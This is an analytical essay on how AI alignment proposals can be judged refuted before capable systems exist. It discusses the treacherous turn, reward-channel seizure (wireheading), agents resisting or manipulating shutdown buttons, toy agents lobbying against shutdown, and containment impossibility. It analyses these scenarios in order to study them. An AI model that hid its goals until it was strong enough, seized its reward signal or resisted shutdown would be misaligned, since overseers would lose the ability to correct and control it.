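# What can count as refuting an AI alignment proposal before capable systems exist

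## What an alignment proposal claims and what would show it false

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to act as the people responsible for it intend. An alignment proposal is a claim that a stated method will do this. For example, a proposal might claim that training a system on people's ratings of its answers will make it helpful, or that having one system check another's work will catch sabotage. Researchers have made many such proposals over the past quarter-century, and other researchers have declared a good number of them refuted, often by argument alone, before anyone had a system to test them on. Some of those arguments prove what they were meant to prove, but others prove much less, and the first step in judging one is to establish what the proposal claims.

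### Why the objections came before the systems

Much of the vocabulary comes from the mid-2010s, when the systems at issue were hypothetical. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. They granted that most of the engineering could not begin without working designs for such systems, but theoretical work could. Theorists needed something definite to reason about, and they often chose an ideal optimiser, a theoretical agent that finds the best action for its objective without limits on computation or knowledge.

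The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter specified in 2000. According to Arbital, a reference website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and other alignment theorists wrote in the mid-2010s, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to rewards, then searches for the strategy that will earn the most future reward. No physical computer could run it. *Unbounded analysis* defends studying such programs by pointing to the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. Nobody could run that program either, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, but Shannon had at least specified what a machine would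 have to do to play chess. The article also concedes that because nobody can run the code, some errors go uncaught, and the results may not carry over to realistic systems.

Theorists also worried about testing itself. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*), Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter machines cause fewer and fewer accidents. Researchers then test a new, more general system in a closed environment, get excellent results, and release it, with disastrous consequences. He calls this the treacherous turn, in which a system switches from good to bad behaviour once it can successfully act against its overseers. A weak system with bad goals has a reason to behave well, since bad behaviour would lead its makers to correct it or shut it down.

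Arbital's *Context disaster* illustrates the mechanism with a deliberately oversimplified fable. Programmers train a system to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it finds that tickling people also works, and the programmers patch that. Later still it works out that giving people heroin would produce smiles better than anything else, but that the programmers would rewrite its goals if it tried, so it waits.

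The article then puts this in symbols to separate two failures that people often confuse. *V* is how good an outcome is by human lights, with zero meaning the system was never run, and *U* is the goal the system actually pursues. Early on, the system picks the plan that scores highest on *U* from a small set, and later it picks from a much larger set. Things go wrong when the programmers expect *V* above zero from the early plan but the later plan has an expected *V* below zero. If the system also expected *V* above zero from its early plan, it was hiding nothing, and the failure came only from the larger set of plans. If the system already expected *V* below zero from that early plan while the programmers expected the opposite, the failure is a treacherous turn.

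In the longer-menu case, nobody could have found a bad intention by inspecting the young system, because it had none. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* rests much of the case for early objections on this point. It argues that people have to foresee some failures because observation, even of a system's reasoning, would reveal them too late. On this argument, foresight is needed if even one of the treacherous turns that theorists have described is real. That seems to be a good reason to look ahead, but it does not show that any particular proposal fails. Critics disliked early objections for a different reason. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, complained that Bostrom had pronounced AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods. Joseph Weizenbaum had also warned the public, but about ELIZA, a chatbot he had already built himself.

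Part of this picture is now out of date, because systems that rival skilled people at many tasks already exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports METR's November figure as about one working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The measure also credits a system with tasks it completes only half the time, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Systems do less well on everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good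 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. "Before capable systems exist" therefore now means before systems exist that outdo people in every area, and anyone with a proposal for current systems can test it.

### The form of a proposal

Stated in full, an alignment proposal is the claim that method *M*, applied to systems of class *S* in conditions *C*, gives property *P* always, or with probability at least *p*. The class *S* specifies the target system, meaning the kind of system the proposal is meant for and its level of ability. Hardly anyone states all of this, which causes a surprising share of the disagreement.

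Suppose a company uses an AI system to write changes to its software and fears that the system might plant security holes. Its engineers propose that a second copy of the system read every change and block any that contains a planted hole. *M* is the second copy's review. *S* is the class of language models that program no better than a skilled human. *C* covers changes of up to 500 lines, with no messages passing between the two copies. *P* is that the second copy blocks the hole. One engineer claims that this always happens, while a more cautious colleague claims only that it happens at least 999 times in 1,000.

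If the second copy approves even one 300-line change with a planted hole, the "always" claim is false, however contrived the change. A proof that such a change must exist would also refute it. The cautious colleague's weaker claim would survive, because it allows for occasional misses. Refuting that claim takes either a measured miss rate or a strong argument about how often misses would occur. If a critic tries 10,000 planted holes, a miss rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten misses. If 30 got through, the odds of that happening by bad luck would be below one in a million, assuming independent trials. Without counting misses, the critic might instead show that both copies share a blind spot that the copy writing the code can exploit on nearly every attempt. An argument that this could merely happen sometimes would not refute the weaker claim.

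A claim that gives a frequency or probability must also specify the population it covers, and the proposer can cheat on this as easily as the critic. For example, a second reader might catch 999 in 1,000 of the holes that human testers thought up, but hardly any of the holes that a capable system would choose to plant.

Suppose a critic argues instead that two copies of a superintelligent system would each foresee the other's reasoning, and so could conspire without communicating. The critic may well be right, but the argument defeats neither claim, because *S* stops at the level of a skilled human programmer. A hole buried in a 40,000-line change also defeats neither claim, because it lies outside *C*. However, if the company installs a much stronger model next year and keeps the second reader, it is making a new claim with a larger *S*, and the argument about conspiracy applies to that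 claim in full. Critics who reason about superintelligence often suspect that this will happen, and the suspicion is reasonable, but their objection is then to the new claim and not to the original two.

Conditions also matter in practice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to build an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board with only the features thought relevant would have missed this solution, because the simulation would not have allowed it.

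A refutation's scope conditions are the things that must be true of a system for the refutation to apply to it. The treacherous turn has several. The system must have goals that diverge from its makers' goals, and it must understand its makers well enough to know what would reassure them. It must also expect to reach a point where reassurance no longer matters. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, places that point at the level of ability where an agent can take what it wants by force or resist being shut down. Some of these conditions can already be measured. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a safety report, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company found more signs than in the previous model that the system recognises when it is being tested. A system that can do this meets one precondition for behaving well only when watched,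 but it may meet none of the others.

### Four verdicts

An objection to a proposal can end in one of four verdicts.

- *False as stated.* Someone has shown a failure that the proposal's own wording rules out, inside *S* and *C*: a single case against "always", or too high a rate against "usually".
- *False in a particular range of capability.* The method fails for systems above some level of ability (or, less often, below one), and the objection leaves other levels alone. A proposal whose *S* includes that range has to give the range up. A proposal whose *S* stops short of it loses nothing.
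- *Unsupported.* The reasons that people have offered for the proposal do not make it likely. It may still be true.
- *Not refuted.* The objection leaves the proposal where it was, usually because a scope condition fails or because the critic has answered a stronger claim than the proposer made.

A proposal can be unsupported but not refuted, and most new proposals probably are. Suppose the engineers test the second reader on 200 planted holes and it blocks all of them. If its true miss rate were one in 100, ten times the limit in the cautious claim, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of blocking all 200. The engineers would need roughly 3,000 trials without a miss to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. Until then the cautious claim lacks support, although no result has counted against it.

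Taken alone, the treacherous turn shows only that a proposal is "unsupported", though people usually present it as a refutation. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), set it against what he called the safety test objection, that developers could test a system rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. Bostrom replies that a friendly system and an unfriendly one would both pass. The odds that a system is safe after it passes a test equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the chance that a safe system passes and divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. If both chances are close to one, passing barely changes the odds. The reply therefore removes the support that testing seemed to give a proposal. To show that the system is unsafe, a critic must also argue that method *M* tends to produce systems with bad goals and the ability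 to hide them.

Danaher thought the reply was coherent but hard to accept. It suggests that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn, and even that a dangerous system might already exist and be concealing the danger. He guessed that Bostrom, as a good Bayesian, would discount the possibility after enough reassuring evidence. Under Bayes' rule, such evidence lowers the probability only to the extent that an unsafe system would sometimes slip up, which is plausible for a clumsy system but much less so for a very capable one.

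*Context disaster* answers with an analogy to two barrels. Random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about barrel A and none about barrel B, though they may still tell us something about B if the barrels are alike. A system when weak and the same system when strong are two barrels. So are electrons before and after some date, yet nobody worries that electrons will change. The article therefore argues that the doubt has to rest on substantive reasons to think the barrels differ, such as the incentive to behave well under observation. It also admits that simple mathematics does not settle how much carries over. This seems the right place to leave the general argument, since the rest depends on the details of particular methods and systems.

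### "Difficult", "unsupported" and "refuted"

When alignment theorists call a problem difficult, they do not necessarily mean that no proposal for solving it can succeed, though readers often take it that way. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* warns against this reading and distinguishes several degrees of difficulty. At the mild end, a problem has a straightforward solution that somebody must still carry out. A problem may also be solvable with extra effort, but the added time gives careless competitors an advantage; the article compares this to making an operating system secure, which adds rather more than 5 per cent to development time. Other problems have a solution that looks simple in principle, but people may botch it or be unable to tell whether they have. Some seem to have a solution that nobody yet knows how to find, and finding it may take new ideas and many years. Others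 look unsolvable with any realistic amount of effort, so designers must avoid them.

The grade that deserves the most attention is the problem that is easy to solve if someone foresees it, but whose early forms do not force a general solution. The smile fable is an example. The patch against tickling worked, but its success did not lead the programmers to the general fault. They had given the system the wrong goal, and the fault came back as heroin. A proposal to patch each kind of misbehaviour as it appears holds for the weak system but not for the strong one, so the verdict is "false in a particular range of capability". Such problems are also the best argument for raising objections early, because they give no sufficient warning. There is no consensus on how difficult alignment is overall, and much of the dispute is about how many problems belong in this grade.

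None of these grades amounts to "false as stated". Yet people repeating an argument regularly turn "unsupported" or "difficult" into "refuted", mostly for respectable reasons. When a mistake could be catastrophic, whoever decides whether to switch the system on should leave it off whether the proposal is unsupported or false. Soares and Fallenstein hold that even extensive testing, combined with a gut feeling that the system will go on working, is not enough when the stakes are so high. That is a sensible judgement about support. But a researcher deciding what to work on needs to know which verdict applies, because an unsupported proposal needs more evidence, while a false one is a reason to work on something else. Some critics also adopt rules under which a proposal fails without anyone having shown it false, such as rejecting it if any plausible story of failure exists (the worst-case standard)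 or presuming it flawed until it has survived sustained attack (the presumption of failure).

Qualifications also get lost when arguments are summarised. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that simple penalties for manipulation and deception "seem doomed to failure", because an agent could avoid whatever technical definition its designers had given those words. Their argument applies only to agents clever enough to do this, and a summary that omits that condition turns it into a claim about penalties in general. They called another technique, utility indifference, a partial solution. It aims to let operators switch an agent's goals without giving the agent any reason to cause or prevent the switch. Summaries rarely keep qualifications such as "partial".

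If a proposer does not say whether a proposal would work "always" or "usually", a critic can assume "always" and produce one counterexample. Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic critics, does not ask for "always". In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful system that carried out some pivotal superhuman feat of engineering with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. By that standard, a critic cannot refute a proposal just by describing one way things might go wrong, but must argue that disaster is likely.

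People on the other side make the same mistake. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book predicting human extinction without filling it with evidence. If they are right, the prediction is unsupported, but they would need a different argument to show that it is false.

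## Proofs about idealised agents and programs

Some critics refute a proposal by deduction. They formally define an agent or a program, work out what follows, and present the result as a theorem or as something the agent would certainly do. If the proof is correct, the result holds wherever its premises hold, and nobody needs to build anything to confirm it. A proposer can reply by finding an error in the proof or by showing that a premise is false of the target system, so that the result may not hold there. Most of the interesting argument has been about whether the premises are true of the target system.

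### AIXI and its reward channel

AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximiser, favours simple hypotheses about its surroundings, halving a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. AIXI receives reward as a number alongside its other observations, and its definition does not specify what produces the number. An obvious alignment proposal is therefore to have a person reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something they like, so that it learns to do what they like.

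The computer scientist Nick Hay observed that AIXI would seize its reward channel instead of trying to please the person who presses the reward button. AIXI's hypotheses include the correct one, that reward depends on the button and only indirectly on the person's opinion. On that hypothesis, an agent that controls the button collects the maximum reward at every step, which an agent that pleases the person can at best match. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that building the button into the agent as a sealed box would not help, because an agent that understood the situation would still be motivated to take control. Researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward. In other kinds of reward hacking, the measure works as designed but captures the designers' intention badly.

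Hutter thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. But he expected AIXI to avoid hacking directly into its own reward feedback, because this was unlikely to help its long-term survival. He and Hay were discussing the same definition but disagreed about the world around the agent, specifically whether an agent that has taken control of its reward channel can expect to keep receiving reward for as long as one that has not.

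The conclusion also requires that the agent be able to seize the channel. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes taking over the keyboard or camera that determines reward as optimal "if this is feasible". In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, the agent moves around a grid on which one tile lets it alter its own sensors. Every later reward then reads as roughly 10,000,000,000,000,000, far more than anything else on the grid offers. The demonstration illustrates the deduction well, but since its designer supplied the tile, it is no evidence about whether a real system would find a way to alter its own sensors.

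Whether an agent seizes its reward channel can depend heavily on its chance of success. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 a step for obeying and may try once to seize the channel. It succeeds with probability *q* and then earns 1 a step from then on. If it fails, its makers cut off the reward and it earns 0 after that. Seizing is worth *q* a step on average, so the agent tries only if *q* exceeds 0.9. A vastly capable agent might have a *q* close to 1, but one that can barely operate a web browser might have a *q* of 0.01, in which case the same premises imply that it will obey.

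The threshold also depends on what the agent loses if it fails. Suppose the makers respond to a failed attempt only by closing the hole, so that the agent loses one step's reward and then goes back to earning 0.9. If it values each step 1 per cent less than the step before, it will try whenever *q* exceeds about 0.08, so the makers would probably catch it trying while it was still weak. Under the harsher rule, they would see no attempt until *q* passed 0.9, and perhaps not even then, because an agent that expects its chances to improve has a reason to wait.

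Hay's observation therefore refutes the button proposal within a particular range of capability, which depends on the situation as well as the agent. It does not refute every use of reward, because a designer can change what the agent does with it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value. They removed the incentive to wirehead by constraining the agent's actions in terms of its beliefs, without listing which actions count as wireheading. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar change, in which the agent judges outcomes by an estimated utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. An agent that maximises reward works against one safeguard after another, but this change removes the problem. The designers must still specify the assumptions from which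 the agent learns its utility function, and they could get those wrong.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve more by continuing to run. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether some goal could avoid this. They wanted an agent that pursues its normal goal until someone presses a button, then shuts down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should build only agents that also obey shutdown commands.

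Soares and colleagues modelled an agent that acts once before its programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button and once after. The simplest design scores the agent on its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and on a goal that rewards shutting down if somebody does. They proved that this design can fail in two ways. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will sacrifice some of its normal goal to prevent the press. If it scores too high, the agent will make sacrifices to cause the press, and it might even do something harmful so that its programmers press the button.

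Utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, balances the two cases. Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes the further aim that the agent should want to keep the button in working order. In the 2015 version the agent scores *N* without a press and *S* + *f*(*a*) after one, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed, *a*] − E[*S* | pressed, *a*]

and E means the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have expected had nobody pressed the button. The second takes away what it expects to score by shutting down. Whatever action it chooses first, its expected total is therefore the same with a press as without one.

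Once the agent sees the button pressed, its last action cannot change *f*(*a*), so it does whatever *S* rewards and shuts down. Before the press, it will not give up even a little utility just to change the chance of a press, and it behaves exactly as an agent with the normal goal would if that agent believed nobody would press the button.

That last property is also the flaw. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Under the normal goal, software that obeys a stop command is worth 100, and software that ignores it is worth 101 because it is slightly quicker to write. If someone presses the button, the shutdown goal gives 0 for machinery that stops and −1,000 for machinery that carries on. The correction for the obedient software is 100 − 0 = 100, so its total after a press is 100. The correction for the disobedient software is 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101, so its total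 is −1,000 + 1,101 = 101. The agent writes the disobedient software, and would still do so if the penalty were a million. These numbers are invented, but Soares and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind has no reason to pass its shutdown behaviour on to anything it builds, or to keep that behaviour when it rewrites itself.

They used a coin toss to show a second flaw. The agent's normal goal gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so its expected score from just watching the toss is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm.

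*Corrigibility* thus refutes the claim that this function meets all the requirements. It concludes only tentatively that no simple combination of this form will work. The paper also notes that simple programs are easy to switch off, and that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider disabling the button, manipulating its programmers or building agents without buttons. Some current systems already write software that keeps running after they stop, so the assumption that an agent can build things is no longer far-fetched. The assumption that it maximises a fixed utility function is much less certain.

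*Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference gives a weak form of the desired behaviour if, among other conditions, the person in charge stays vigilant and keeps the ability to shut everything down, including any agents that the first agent built. Indifference does not ensure that the person keeps this ability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that a cruder version of indifference is brittle, because the agent will use the button's parts for something else if it benefits even slightly from doing so.

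### Replies that change a premise

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) traces part of the problem to how the 2015 paper models the agent. In that model, the agent's utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can alter it (Holtman calls this "Platonic"), so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman put the function inside the world, where an accident or the agent itself can change it. Such an agent uses its current goals to judge a future in which its goals are different. It usually finds that future worse, so it protects its current goals, including the part that makes it shut down.

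Holtman developed the proof alongside a simulation of a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 until people press a button to stop production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to change when the button is pressed. Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 ended the lobbying, but raising it to 2.5 made the agent lobby for an earlier press. Soares and colleagues had proved that these two failures occur. With a correction term that the agent calculated for itself, it did not lobby, however effective Holtman made lobbying.

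The corrected agent needed a further repair because it was indifferent to whether a second assembly line it built would obey stop signals or ignore them. Holtman added a large penalty for any situation in which the shutdown goal could no longer be met to a minimum standard, and the agent then built the obedient line. But the penalty does not cover a machine that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that an advanced agent will usually want to keep control over what it builds. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption, and the original requirement was for a guarantee.

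The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent always has a best action available that leaves its reward function intact, and that the physics of its world does not depend on which reward function it holds. Holtman tested the first premise with an imaginary Bribal Cat, which offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it refused 5,004 and accepted 5,006. He concluded that no design can be corrigible in every possible universe. This is an impossibility result too, but it is hardly a reason to give up on shutdown buttons, because our universe may not contain a Bribal Cat.

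The philosopher Elliott Thornley approached the problem more generally in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the six assumptions behind his argument. For example, the agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available, and it must plan by reasoning backwards from the end. It must also care only about where its actions lead, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thornley showed that such an agent acts on its overall preferences among the likely results. The theorem does not establish that agents would expect to do more good by staying on, but many plausibly would, and they would therefore favour preventing shutdown.

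Thornley avoids this problem by giving up completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. His agent has preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between futures of different lengths. If it valued a short run and a long run equally, a small improvement to the long run would make it prefer that one. Because it has no preference between them, it still has none after the small improvement, and so has no reason to give anything up for more time.

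Thornley and his collaborators, and later Cullen and colleagues, tested this idea by training simple agents on gridworlds, which are simulated boards of a few squares. They reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length more or less at random while still doing well within each length. So training can produce the pattern Thornley wants, at least in very simple agents. But an agent on a gridworld cannot invent ways to protect itself, so the experiments cannot show whether the pattern would hold in an agent that could.

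Newer impossibility results need the same scrutiny. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single numerical reward, no such reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of environments. These environments are finite, may be only partly visible to the agent, and include a shutdown action after which the agent earns nothing. A proposer can check whether the theorem's conditions hold. The agent must actually maximise the sum, which training it with rewards does not guarantee, and it must have only one stream of reward. The theorem also rules out only a reward function that works throughout the class, not one that works in a particular warehouse.

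The paper drops the premise of a single reward stream and gives its agent several rewards in strict order of priority. The safety rewards rule out certain actions before the task reward counts. Researchers have also varied other premises, as in the off-switch game, where the agent is uncertain of its own goal. The theorem refutes the claim that maximising a single well-chosen reward will keep an agent corrigible in every environment. It does not apply to proposals for a known environment or for a system that does not maximise a sum of rewards, though their proposers still have to show that they work.

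### Checking every program and checking one

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that nobody can contain a superintelligence, whatever its goals, because containing it would require a calculation that no computer can perform. The final version appeared in a journal in 2021 and attracted a lot of press attention.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, which could determine for any program whether running it would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, harms people. The new program harms people if and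 only if *T* stops on *I*. The harm checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

That argument is sound for programs in general. To extend it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that checking a superintelligence is as hard as checking every program.

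*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objected that engineers need to check only the program they have written, not arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Against the extra assumption, the paper argued that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to work out for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle because of this ability.

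Turing's theorem shows that no procedure gives the right answer for every program. It does not follow that there is a program for which no procedure gives the right answer, and that claim is false. For any one program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be right about it. People may have no way to find out which procedure is right. That can be a serious difficulty, but it depends on the program, and Turing's theorem does not show that it arises for any given program.

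An example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose themselves has since turned out rather well for the other side. The busy beaver problem asks, roughly, how much a program of a given size can write before it stops. No procedure solves it for all sizes. In 2016 they reported that about 40 programs with only five states were still unresolved, and took this as a sign of how hard it would be to check a superintelligence. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a proof that a computer checked. The general problem remains as unsolvable as before. (The effort that five states required is not encouraging for anyone with a much larger program, of course.)

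The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. The theorem rules out a checker that meets both conditions for every program, but a cautious checker could still approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. This would block some harmless programs, but for containment that mistake is tolerable. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the corresponding point about halting, that an algorithm may still answer the question for some inputs. Designers can also start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof.

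Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that software meets its specification, works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argued that a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. They may be right that the restrictions would make a system much less useful. An agent that constantly writes and runs its own code, for instance, is close to what their assumption describes. But that argument is about how much usefulness must be given up for safety, and it has little to do with the halting problem. If the agent may run each program for no more than an hour, anyone can check whether a program stops in time by running it in isolation for an hour. Predicting what the program would do to the world in that hour is far harder, and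 CSER agrees that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

In its press release, the Max Planck Society correctly explained that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, but the headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, omitted the distinction.

Similar inferences still appear. To support the claim that alignment is not solvable, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites results showing that verification is undecidable for sufficiently expressive programs, though it grants that narrower problems may be solvable. It also cites the difficulty of LTL model checking, a technique that may take a prohibitive amount of computation in the worst case. Chip designers use such techniques anyway, because many of the designs they check are not worst cases. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025)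 proves that no checker can confirm every truth. A checker with this limitation might still catch every security hole that anyone plants.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is more careful about this than most, because it separates two obstacles. The first is true undecidability, which arises when the proof has to cover an unlimited range of cases. The second is the amount of computation needed. A procedure to check the safety of a fixed, finite system does exist, but in the worst case it would need an impractical amount of computation. A language model with fixed weights and a limited input length faces only this second obstacle. The worst-case result does not show that any particular model is impractical to check, but it does give good reason to doubt anyone who promises an efficient method that works for every model. It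 does not count against a promise about a single model, though that promise is unsupported until whoever made it produces the method.

### Preferences and mistakes

Many proposals depend on an AI learning what people want by watching what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation is not enough, even when combined with a preference for simple explanations.

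Suppose Maria eats cake every evening. She may like cake and be acting sensibly. She may want to be healthy but have no willpower. Or she may hate cake and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations fit her past behaviour and will fit her future behaviour too.

In the formal version, a person has a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows how the person would behave in every situation, so more data cannot help. They also cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever an AI does without knowing the true reward, its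 loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and found that three useless explanations are close to the simplest possible. In the first, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as they do. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment. In the third, the person wants to avoid everything they do and always acts against that wish. A few lines of code can generate each of these from the behaviour itself. Simplicity also cannot distinguish the right explanation from one that reverses both what the person wants and how they act on it, which produces the same behaviour. An AI that adopted the reversed explanation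 would work against the person as hard as it could.

These results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could always devise a language in which the right explanation is very short. The further claim that the right explanation is more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture, supported by evidence about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree over what counts as rational. The mirror-image result is damaging even without this conjecture.

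Unlike the argument about AIXI, this one does not depend on how capable the AI is, because the theorem already assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of behaviour. A proposal to have an advanced AI watch people and work out what they want fails as stated if it relies only on observation and simplicity. But most practical methods also include an assumption about how wants lead to choices.

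The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. If Maria takes cake 73 times in 100 and fruit the other 27, then under this assumption cake is worth about 1 unit more to her than fruit, since the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. An observer who assumed that she was noisily perverse, choosing worse options more often, would get −1 from the same data, so the data determine only the size of the difference and its sign comes from the assumption.

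People depart from noisy rationality in some known ways. If Maria keeps giving in to a temptation that she regrets, a method that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she is getting what she wants. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with preferences. Others assume less. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that even if people may choose differently when they face the same options twice, a weak assumption linking the probability of a choice to a preference can be enough to recover what they prefer.

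People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. By the theorem, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope to find a small set from which an AI could learn the rest. They regard their result as "no reason for despair", but a proposer still has to state an assumption and defend it, which is hard to do with more behavioural data. For example, if Maria says that she regrets the cake, an observer who believes her has assumed that what she says is a better guide to what she wants than what she eats.

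### What formalisation buys

With a formal definition, the two sides can at least agree on what the specification implies. Holtman could accept the theorems in *Corrigibility* and still say exactly which premise he rejected, and CSER could do the same with the assumption that a superintelligence runs arbitrary programs. Arguments about "advanced AI" in general rarely reach such agreement, because the proposer answers each objection by saying that the system would not be like that, and the critic answers each repair by imagining a cleverer system. Neither can do this with AIXI in a specified environment, because the definitions determine whether it does better by seizing the channel.

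The agreement covers only the specification, though, and a company that rewards its model for good work is dealing with an actual model. To learn whether Hay's observation applies to that model, the company would have to find out whether it pursues reward at all and how good a chance it would have of seizing the reward channel, neither of which anyone can work out from the definition of AIXI.

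## Failure stories and the worst-case standard

The proofs about AIXI and its relatives start from a definition of what the agent pursues. Nobody can supply that definition for a system that has yet to be trained. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers in small steps to improve its performance on training data, and they cannot work out beforehand how the trained network will behave in new situations. A critic who wants to reject a training method before anyone has tried it therefore needs another kind of argument. One option is to tell a failure story, a consistent account of how the method could lead to disaster, without claiming that it is likely.

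### Christiano's method

In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system and trying to tell a plausible story about how it goes wrong. In the story, the system may turn out "egregiously misaligned", which means that it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Or it may be uncompetitive, so much more expensive or less useful than a system trained without the safeguard that people would use the unsafe one instead. He rejects the training method if he can find a plausible story of either kind.

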